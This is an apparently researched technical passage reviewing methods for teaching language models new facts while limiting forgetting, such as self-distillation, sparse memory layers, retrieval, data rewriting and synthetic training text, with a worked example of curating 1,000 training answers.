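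It may seem odd that a model can learn a new answer while a penalty holds it to a teacher that doesn't know the answer. A simplified calculation shows how. With λ and τ both equal to 1, the loss on a single token is lowest when

p(y) = ½ q(y), plus ½ if y is the correct token

So if the teacher gives "Greece" almost no probability for Bergadena, the trained model gives it about half and divides the rest among other countries in the same proportions as the teacher. Greece is then usually the top answer. With τ = 0.5, it gets between 50% and 63%, depending on how concentrated the teacher's guesses are. A possible drawback is that much of the probability stays on other countries, so the model might still give an old guess if it samples its answers at random.

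The calculation also suggests a problem with contradictions. If the teacher is certain that Milan is in Italy and the new data puts it in Greece, each country gets a probability of 50% when τ = 1. When τ = 0.5, Greece gets about 63%, but Italy still gets about 37%. Kaplan and colleagues tested new facts, not contradictions.

Their memory model explains why penalties on the weights did so little. Learning a fact about a new subject n changes the memory matrix by an amount of size

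η ‖u_a − ū‖ ‖k_n‖

The penalty doesn't depend on any old subject, so Bergadena and Loc_fcfb46ee get the same penalty if their keys have the same length, even though learning about Bergadena disturbs what the model knows about Milan far more. Strengthening the penalty therefore suppresses harmless changes as well as harmful ones.

Self-distillation penalises changes in the probabilities of the answers, which is where the interference causes errors. It measures these changes only on the training questions, which may not include any about Milan. Kaplan and colleagues argue that the protection still extends to subjects missing from those questions because the model represents them much like the subjects that are included, so the overlap that would spread the damage to Milan also spreads the correction.

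Two further results support this account. With self-distillation, learning about name-like towns moved the representations of known places only about as far as learning about random identifiers had. The penalty also worked about as well when it covered only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position, which include the likely wrong answers, the ones most able to overtake a stored fact. Covering 76 random tokens instead gave no protection.

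Chen and colleagues also tried a KL penalty towards what they call the original model, but it barely helped. Recall of trivia after further fact training was 38.9% with the penalty and 37.8% without it. If the original model was the one from before training on the first set of facts, it couldn't recall those facts, so the penalty couldn't protect them. The second training stage also included no old facts, while half the training questions in Kaplan and colleagues' main experiment were about known facts. An output penalty probably needs a teacher model that can recall the old facts and training questions similar to them.

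Under those conditions, self-distillation seems to work quite generally. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters kept about 95% of their best-known facts, 2 to 3 percentage points less than when trained only on known facts. For facts the models knew only partly, self-distillation prevented about 90% of the loss. After training on Alpaca's ordinary instructions, accuracy on known facts was 85.2% with self-distillation and 79.5% with normal fine-tuning, and response quality was about the same.

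### Limiting which weights can change

A developer who wants to change only a model's format or style may prefer that it learn no new facts. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers of their 1.5-billion-parameter model, it learned to answer in the right format and kept 93.1% of the known facts, but learned just 1% of the new ones. Training parts of the feed-forward layers gave results in between. When they trained one such part, the model learned 24.2% of the new facts and kept 88.3% of the known ones. Freezing weights therefore mostly reduces learning and forgetting together. In the two larger models, even training the whole attention block caused forgetting, so Kaplan and colleagues had to restrict training to one of its matrices.

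A different architecture may offer a better trade-off between learning new facts and keeping old ones. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) replaced one feed-forward layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory of a million slots, each with a key and a value. For each token, the memory layer compares a query with the keys, picks the 32 best matches in each of four parallel lookups, and outputs a weighted sum of their values. An ordinary feed-forward layer, by contrast, uses all its weights for every token.

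Training every slot that a new fact uses still causes forgetting, because some of those slots also serve grammar or general knowledge. Lin and colleagues therefore score each slot with a formula that search engines use to find a document's distinctive words:

score = (slot's share of uses in this batch) × log( (B + 1) / (b + 1) )

B is the number of batches in a sample of general text (here 1,000), and b is how many of them use the slot. A slot that accounts for 1% of the uses in the new batch scores 0.046 if nine of the general batches also use it, and 0 if all of them do. Only the values in the 500 highest-scoring slots change. Far fewer were enough for some facts, and the model could learn the name of the cat in the sitcom Rising Damp by changing 25 slots.

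In one experiment, researchers taught a model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, using batches that each contained paraphrases of a single fact. The model learned a similar amount with each of three methods, but its score on a separate set of general questions fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% with low-rank adapters and 11% with sparse memory. Part of this difference comes from the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, because the sparse method used a simpler one. But the model still forgot less with sparse memory when all three methods used the same optimiser.

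The scoring rule protects slots that general text uses often. A little-known fact, such as the location of a small Greek town, may depend on slots that general text rarely uses, which the rule would leave unprotected. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that fully preserving question answering might require protecting every slot that an old question uses. An average score on general questions could miss the loss of little-known facts.

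Most existing models have no such memory. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) added one to a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model by replacing three of its feed-forward layers with memory layers and training those on general conversations. They report fast learning with little forgetting, but full fine-tuning is a weak comparison because it learned little in the same number of steps. Since feed-forward layers hold much of a model's factual knowledge, replacing them may also destroy facts before the model learns new ones.

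### Learning from the model's own answers

The wording of the training answers can matter as well. Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to imitate text that someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods on maths, science questions and the use of software tools. When both methods performed equally well on the new task, the models that learned from their own answers kept more of their earlier abilities.

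Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting depended on how far the model's outputs on the new task had moved from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. This shift accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among their language models. A small experiment shows why the source of the answers matters. A network had to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one. Reinforcement learning tended to settle on correct labels the network was already likely to give, while imitation pushed it towards whichever labels the researchers had picked. When the researchers instead picked the correct labels closest to the network's existing outputs, imitation caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

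This advantage depends on having many correct outputs to choose from, as with proofs, but only one country is the right answer for Bergadena. Reinforcement learning also can't reward an answer the model never gives, so it works better for facts the model has partly learned than for facts it hasn't learned.

The KL rule also doesn't seem to explain the experiment with invented towns. The model learned about name-like towns and random identifiers equally well, so its outputs on the new questions probably changed by similar amounts. Yet learning about the name-like towns did far more damage. The rule may work well across training methods on one task, but it doesn't account for the overlap between new and old subjects.

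### Keeping new facts outside the weights

A developer can avoid these problems by using retrieval-augmented generation, which leaves the weights unchanged. A typical system turns each stored passage into a vector and picks the passages whose vectors are closest to that of the user's question. A document is available as soon as the system has stored it, much as the hippocampus can store an event after a single experience.

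*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* compares learning through weight changes with learning from examples in the input. In the paper, a network that could learn only by changing its weights couldn't pick up a category from a few examples, even when a simple rule defined it. It also forgot one category while training on the next, unless the examples were interleaved.

Models can often do more with a fact in the prompt than with one in their weights, as Cohen and colleagues found for the consequences of edited facts. Chen and colleagues found that stored facts can be hard to use even for trivial tasks. After training on their best mixture of data, the model recalled about half of the random codes. But it was right only 11.2% of the time when the question named two keys and asked for the value of the first, and 3.4% of the time when it had to change one character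 of a value. With the codes in the prompt, either task would need little more than copying.

Retrieval has its own form of interference, though. Psychologists have long known that the more facts people learn about someone, the harder it is for them to remember any one of those facts. They call this the fan effect. In *The Interference Gap*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) looked for the same effect in retrieval systems. They had 112 people study sentences such as "The lawyer is in the park" and later tell them apart from recombined ones. They also gave a person's name to several retrieval systems and checked whether the intended sentence ranked first.

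| Sentences about the same person | People | Dense Passage Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.2% | 94.1% |
| 2 | 82.4% | 76.3% |
| 4 | 71.8% | 58.2% |
| 8 | not tested | 44.7% |

HippoRAG links people, places and other entities in a graph modelled on a theory of the hippocampus. Its fitted rate of decline was 0.44, compared with 0.41 for people and 0.67 for Dense Passage Retrieval, a standard system that compares vectors. The human scores in the paper imply a rate about twice the fitted one, so the ranking is more informative than the numbers.

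The comparison with people is also uneven because the participants judged complete sentences, while the retrieval systems received only a name, which fits every sentence about that person equally well. Some of the systems' errors may therefore come from ambiguous queries rather than poor memory. But users ask ambiguous questions too, and a search about Bergadena could easily return a document about a similar town. The right document is still stored, unlike an erased fact, so a more specific question or a better search can find it.

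### Moving facts from the prompt into the weights

In the brain, the hippocampus is thought to train the neocortex. Something similar is possible in a language model, because the same network can act as both teacher and student. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, do this in four steps:

1. The student receives a question and writes its own answer.
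2. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the student, receives the same question together with an example of a good answer.
3. At each token of the student's answer, the method compares the two distributions over the next token.
4. Training moves the student's distribution towards the teacher's.

After enough training, the student should answer without the example the way the teacher answers with it. In Kaplan and colleagues' version of self-distillation, the teacher has no new information and is used only to preserve the old answers. In this method, the teacher also supplies the new material.

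The method works only if the teacher learns from the example without simply copying it. On tasks that required choosing the right software tool, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters solved 42% without examples and 100% with them. The teacher's outputs also stayed closer to the original model's (a KL divergence of 0.68) than those of a model fine-tuned on the examples (1.26). By the rule in *RL's Razor*, the student should therefore forget less.

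Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the method on new facts, using Wikipedia articles about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after the model's training data ended. They report that the model learned more than it did with ordinary fine-tuning and forgot much less. In another experiment, one model learned three skills in turn without losing the earlier ones. Two other groups independently proposed the same algorithm at about the same time.

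The direction of the KL divergence matters when teaching facts. Suppose the student gives "Greece" a probability of 0.1% and the teacher gives it 99%. If the loss is KL(teacher ‖ student), the gradient pushes up Greece's score with a strength of 0.99. If the loss is KL(student ‖ teacher), the strength is only about 0.01, because this loss gives little weight to tokens to which the student assigns low probability. The method's theory uses the second loss, but Shenfeld and colleagues found that the first worked best in practice. This calculation suggests one reason, at least for unfamiliar facts.

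*iSDFT* (2026) points out that the teacher's distribution is the loss's entire target, which favours learning over stability. The student can therefore pick up any flaw in the teacher. For example, if the teacher names its prompt as the source of a fact, as Sutradhar and Roger's untrained model did, the student might learn to refer to a source that it can't see.

### How far the likeness to the brain goes

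Interleaving is the closest match between these methods and the brain. In both the theory and the networks, new and old material alternate, so the same connections can adjust to both. The match is weaker in how they choose what to rehearse. Saxena and colleagues computed similarities and drew images from a stored training set, which a brain doesn't have. They suggest that a new experience leaves the neurons of overlapping older memories more excitable for a while. During sleep, the hippocampus would replay the new event, and those older memories would reactivate in proportion to the overlap. This would let the brain weight rehearsal by similarity without stored examples, but it is so far only a proposal.

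Task similarity also seems to affect people and neural networks in similar ways. According to *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, networks adapt existing representations when a new task resembles an old one, which speeds up learning but harms performance on the old task. When the tasks are dissimilar, networks form new representations, which is slower but interferes less with the old task. The paper challenges the view that people rely on fundamentally different mechanisms from networks, though similar errors don't prove that the mechanisms are the same.

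Retrieval resembles the hippocampus mainly in its role. The hippocampus represents similar events with quite different patterns, which helps keep them apart. A standard retrieval system gives similar passages similar vectors so that it can find relevant ones, but this also makes the passages compete. Sparse memory layers are closer to the hippocampus in this respect, since each token uses only a few slots. However, they are part of the same network as the rest of the model's knowledge, and they don't give the model a separate store to learn from later.

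Like consolidation, training a student on a teacher's answers uses temporary information to repeatedly guide small changes to a lasting store. But the example in the teacher's prompt comes from a file that the developer keeps, and the training doesn't replay older memories alongside it. The method protects old knowledge by keeping the student's outputs close to what it would already say, which isn't part of complementary learning systems theory.

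## Choosing and writing the data for post-training

Self-distillation and similar methods protect old facts while a model trains. A developer can also act before training starts, by choosing and rewriting the data. The right data depends on the purpose of the post-training (any training after pretraining). Often the purpose is to teach a skill or a style, such as writing biographies in a set form. New facts in the example answers are then a side effect, and the developer can remove them. If the purpose is to teach new facts, the developer has to present each fact many times in many forms.

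### Removing claims the model does not know

The simplest method is to filter the examples. One filter, NOVA, has the model answer each prompt ten times and favours examples where the model's answers agree with one another and with the training answer. But NOVA keeps or drops whole answers, so it can discard a good answer because of a few unfamiliar claims.

Becker and colleagues compared four methods that change the answers instead, using about 3,500 prompts with answers written by volunteers:

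- FLAME replaces each factual answer with one that the model wrote before fine-tuning, on the assumption that it writes only what it knows.
- UNITcut splits the original answer into claims and removes those the model finds improbable.
- Evidence Rewrite also starts from the model's own answer, but checks each claim against Wikipedia and has a second model write a new answer from the claims that pass.
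- Recall Rewrite starts from the original answer and removes the claims that the model can't reliably recall when asked five questions about each.

One original answer said that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. When questioned ten times, the model always gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. Recall Rewrite therefore removed the correct 85% figure and left the rest of the answer unchanged.

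The table shows how Qwen 3 4B did when asked for biographies of 500 people after training on each kind of answer. The percentages leave out claims that Wikipedia neither confirmed nor refuted.

| Training answers | Biographies declined | Correct claims | Share of claims correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| UNITcut | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |
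| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

FLAME probably didn't help because a model's own answers include made-up claims, and training on those answers reinforces them. Recall Rewrite halved the number of correct claims, but it cut the false ones from about 9,000 to about 2,000.

Much of that improvement comes from the model declining to answer. When Becker and colleagues cut the refusals in the training set from 302 to 100, the model declined only 66 biographies, and 43.9% of its claims were correct. UNITcut had a slightly higher percentage and produced many more correct claims. Removing unknown claims therefore seems to help by itself, but less than the headline result suggests.

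### Learning doubtful facts less firmly, or learning them first

Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, leave doubtful facts in the data but discourage the model from becoming certain of them. They mark the factual words in each answer and score each sentence for the risk that it is unsupported. A sentence also takes on the risk of any earlier sentence it directly depends on. For a risky word to which the model gives probability p, the loss is roughly

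loss = −log p − λα log(1 − p)

The first term is the ordinary training loss, and the second grows as p approaches 1. The weight α is larger for riskier sentences, and λ sets the overall strength. If both terms count equally for each word, the loss is lowest at p = 1/(1 + λα). With λ = 0.1, the strength that worked best, and α = 0.5, this is about 95%, so the model still learns the word.

The penalty applies only if the word is the model's first choice and would remain so after its probability was reduced in proportion to the risk. Oddly, a word with the maximum risk score therefore gets no penalty, because reducing its probability to zero would always put another word first.

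The table gives average scores on three factual tests. SEAL, another method in the comparison, adds a special token that the model can shift probability to when a training answer doesn't match its knowledge.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | SEAL | NOVA | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 74.0 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 73.0 | 75.0 | 74.9 | 75.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 71.4 | 67.2 | 72.9 |

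PRISM did best each time, but the evidence is fairly weak. On the smallest model, λ = 0.01 gave a lower score than ordinary fine-tuning, and changing λ moved the scores by more than the reported gain. The tests also gave the model relevant passages or checked its text against a reference, so they mostly measure how well it uses documents, not what it can recall from its weights.

A third option is to teach the facts before the skill. Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024) call their version Prereq-Tune in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*. They first train a low-rank adapter on the facts that the example answers require, then freeze it and train a second adapter on the answers. Because the model already has the facts, the second adapter can learn to write a biography without learning to invent its contents. Finally, they remove the first adapter,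 and the model writes from its pretrained knowledge.

This worked even when all the people in the training data were invented. The researchers trained several versions of the first adapter, each with different facts about the same people. For example, one version might store only Avery Linwood's birth year and another only her birthplace. The biographies paired with each version contained only the facts it stored, so the second adapter had to learn to use whichever facts the first one stored.

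When the model then wrote about real people, 45.3% of its claims were correct, compared with 32.7% after ordinary fine-tuning on real biographies. Training on the invented biographies without the first stage gave 15.4%. The model also wrote shorter biographies after Prereq-Tune, but it was still more accurate when Liu and colleagues compared models that made similar numbers of claims. On short questions the gain was much smaller, from 46.4% to 47.9%.

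The gain may have occurred because the model avoided learning to guess, or because removing the first adapter removed the interference from the new facts. The comparison doesn't separate these two explanations.

The easiest method changes only the order of the data. KnownPatch, from Dang and colleagues, puts a batch of known facts at the end of training. Even when that batch made up only 5% of the data, this protected old facts much better than shuffling did. The comparison doesn't cover how many new facts the model kept, but that matters little to a developer who is only teaching a skill.

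### Teaching a model to abstain

If an answer has too few known claims left to be useful, Recall Rewrite replaces it with a refusal. For example, one original answer correctly traced a lyric to the Beatles' "Dear Prudence", but the model had named U2's "Beautiful Day" all ten times, so the new training answer was a refusal citing insufficient information.

After training on such refusals, the model declined 66% of questions about made-up concepts, compared with 44% after ordinary fine-tuning. But 29% of the questions it refused on this test did have answers, up from 21%. It also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test. Most of these asked for creative writing, which needs few facts.

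Abstention training works best if the developer knows exactly which facts the model has learned, because training it to say "I don't know" about those facts teaches it to refuse questions it could answer. Invented people make this possible, since the developer chooses which facts about them to teach. Liu and colleagues used Prereq-Tune in this way and compared it with training on real questions sorted into known and unknown. On known questions, the model trained with invented people answered 54.9% correctly, compared with 53.2% for the model trained on real questions. It still mistakenly refused 33.6% of them, compared with 35.5%. Both models declined about 85% of the unknown questions.

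### Why one statement is not enough

Suppose the developer does want the model to know that Bergadena is in Greece. Training on that sentence alone doesn't directly teach the model to name Bergadena when asked for Greek towns, or to work out which language people speak there.

Documents have the same limitation on a larger scale. If one passage connects A with B and another connects B with C, the model may learn both connections without learning how A relates to C. Yang, Band and colleagues tested this in *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) with 265 articles and short books, totaling about 1.3 million tokens. Llama 3 8B answered 39.5% of multiple-choice questions about them correctly before training, and did worse after training on the texts themselves.

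Their method, EntiGraph, first has a language model list the important people, places and ideas in each document. The model then takes these in pairs and groups of three and writes about how the document relates them. This turned the 1.3 million tokens into 455 million. After training on the new text, Llama answered 56.2% of the questions correctly without access to the documents.

Accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of the amount of text, so each equal gain required multiplying the text by the same factor. Simple paraphrases helped much less, and Yang and colleagues stopped producing them at 38 million tokens.

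Llama without this training scored 60.4% when a search system gave it relevant passages. Using the EntiGraph-trained model with the same search system raised the score to 62.6%. Retrieval is therefore the better first choice for answering questions about a small collection, and training adds a little more.

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) let the model choose strategies for studying each document, such as putting events on a timeline, quizzing itself or relating a new fact to one it has already learned. The model then writes a separate text for each strategy. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's percentage of correct answers to questions about obscure facts in Wikipedia and about information in companies' financial reports.

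| Training text | Wikipedia | Financial reports |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.9% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% |
| Active Reading | 63.3% | 66.2% |
| None, but with the right document in the prompt | 65.9% | 84.7% |

The gain is large, but Active Reading used about 4 billion generated words, or more than a million for each question in the Wikipedia test. The model had probably also seen these Wikipedia pages in pretraining, so some of the improvement may be better recall of facts it had already partly stored.

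The method also became less effective as the number of documents grew. When the researchers applied it to up to 16 times as many Wikipedia pages, still less than 2% of the encyclopedia, accuracy on the original questions fell substantially. For example, when asked who won a certain award in 2010, one model named Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in another year. Similar facts seem to interfere with each other. Combining a higher learning rate with a much larger amount of ordinary pretraining text restored the lost accuracy.

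They then used Active Reading to generate a trillion tokens from all of Wikipedia, and trained a model on 8 trillion tokens in total, half of them ordinary text. The model's score on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, rose from 7.3% to 23.5%. It scored higher than a Llama model with 405 billion parameters, but was still far from complete recall.

Teaching a model new facts can still damage its recall of known ones when the training uses the pretraining objective. Dang and colleagues continued pretraining on questions and answers, and replaced the known people in the birth-year questions with unknown ones. In a short run, the model's accuracy on other known people's birth years was 56%, compared with 66% when all the training facts were known. With ten times as much data, accuracy was 13%, compared with 82%. They attribute the greater damage to the larger number of updates. However, their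 training data contained only questions and answers, without the variety or ordinary text that Active Reading uses.

### Links or sheer variety

Both methods connect facts with one another and produce varied text, so either the connections or the variety could explain the gains. Under the schema idea, a fact should be easier to learn when a document connects it to something the model already knows.

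Yang and colleagues built a simple mathematical model in which synthetic texts help only by adding links. It represents a language model's knowledge as a list of pairs of items that the language model has seen connected directly. Each synthetic text is made by picking two items, looking for a chain between them in the original documents, and connecting the first item directly to every later one in the chain. The texts state what the documents only implied, without adding new information. Accuracy rises until the language model has learned every pair that a chain connects.

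A formula based on this model fits the EntiGraph results closely, but it has several adjustable parameters and could probably fit many smooth curves. The model also describes links between items within a document, not links between new facts and what the language model already knew, so even strong evidence for it would not show a schema effect.

The evidence that variety helps is more direct. Lin and colleagues checked how many test answers appeared in the text each method produced. Synthetic questions and answers covered the most, but models learned less from them than from Active Reading, whose texts shared less wording with one another.

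In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that generating a large amount of text from a few carefully designed prompts outperformed several more elaborate methods. Methods that used reinforcement learning to improve the training text gained less as they produced more text, because the texts became too similar.

Corrupting the original text may provide enough variety without new sentences. *KItCAT* (2026) trains a model on the original text with parts of the input corrupted, for example by masking. On documents about companies, this scored 26.8, while ordinary training on nine times as much paraphrased text scored 22.4, possibly because a model can't rely on the exact preceding words when some are missing. Combining corruption with paraphrases worked better still.

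One result hints that training text works better when it fits what the model already knows. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 66.3% after training on Active Reading texts it had written itself, but 62.3% after training on texts written by a 70-billion-parameter model. Lin and colleagues suggest that text closer to what a model already understands may be easier to learn from. A difference in diversity seems a less likely explanation, because *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) found that using a larger model to write such documents did not significantly change their diversity.

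The evidence is stronger for varying the documents than for linking them to prior knowledge. A direct test of such links could compare two equally long and equally varied sets of documents about Bergadena, one relating it to real Greek towns and the other to invented towns. If the schema idea is right, a model should learn faster from the first set. The test should also check whether the model forgets facts about the real towns.

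### Sorting 1,000 candidate answers

Suppose a travel company has 1,000 example answers for training an assistant that helps visitors to Greece. The company mainly wants to teach a helpful manner, but some of the facts matter too. If its data resembled Becker and colleagues' data, the answers would contain about 11,500 factual claims. Asking five questions about each claim and collecting two replies to each question would produce 115,000 short replies. Using a helper model to write the questions, judge the replies and rewrite the answers would cost about $13, not counting running the model under test.

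In the same proportions, 325 answers would need no change, 588 would lose some claims and 87 would have too little left to answer the question. The table's split of those 87 is invented. A company with more specialised data should expect more unknown claims.

| Decision | Answers | What the company does | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 325 | Uses the answer unchanged | Experiments |
| Rewrite | 588 | Removes the unknown claims | Experiments |
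| Abstain | 50 | Replaces the answer with "I don't know" | Experiments, which also found too many refusals |
| Retrieve | 25 | Adds a document to the prompt and trains the model to answer from it | Mostly inference |
| Teach at length | 12 | Teaches the fact through varied documents, then uses the original answer | Inference from separate experiments |

Retrieval suits facts that change, such as ferry times. When the timetable is in the prompt, the model can read the times instead of recalling them, so training on the answer doesn't teach it to guess. Teaching at length makes more sense for stable facts that the assistant needs in many contexts, such as which islands belong to which region. The company should also review the claims removed from the 588 rewritten answers, because some may deserve the same treatment.

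This training order is partly inference. Prereq-Tune suggests teaching the 12 facts first, although it discards the adapter that holds them, which the company would want to keep. The documents could include stepping-stone phrases to limit the spread of surprising words, and the company could mix in ordinary text and use self-distillation to protect old facts. It should then question the model again to check that it has learned the 12 facts and hasn't lost others, after which it can train on the example answers. It could finish with a KnownPatch batch, but there may be little left to repair once the unknown claims are gone.

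How well the claims are sorted depends on the questions used to test them. One of Becker and colleagues' original answers said that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. The model gave the right year in nine of ten replies, but every question also asked for the city, and the model got the city wrong three times. Recall Rewrite removed the claim but kept a nearly identical one that it had tested with better questions.

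About 19% of the removed claims had drawn no contradicting replies. The model may know some of these but fail to express them, as with the stored facts that Calderon and colleagues found models couldn't recall directly. Stricter rules would discard more of this knowledge, including partly known facts, which were the best training material in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments. The company could ask the model new questions about these claims before turning any answer into a refusal.

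Filtering can also preserve outdated knowledge. If the model still gives the name of a town's former mayor, its answer will contradict an example answer that names the new one. Recall Rewrite would then remove the correction, and FLAME might train the model on the old name again. The existing replies can help identify these cases. If the model gives the same wrong name ten times, it has probably learned an old fact, while scattered or irrelevant replies suggest that it has learned neither name. The company could check consistent contradictions against a current source, then supply the real updates through retrieval or teach them at length, with the date of the change stated in the text.
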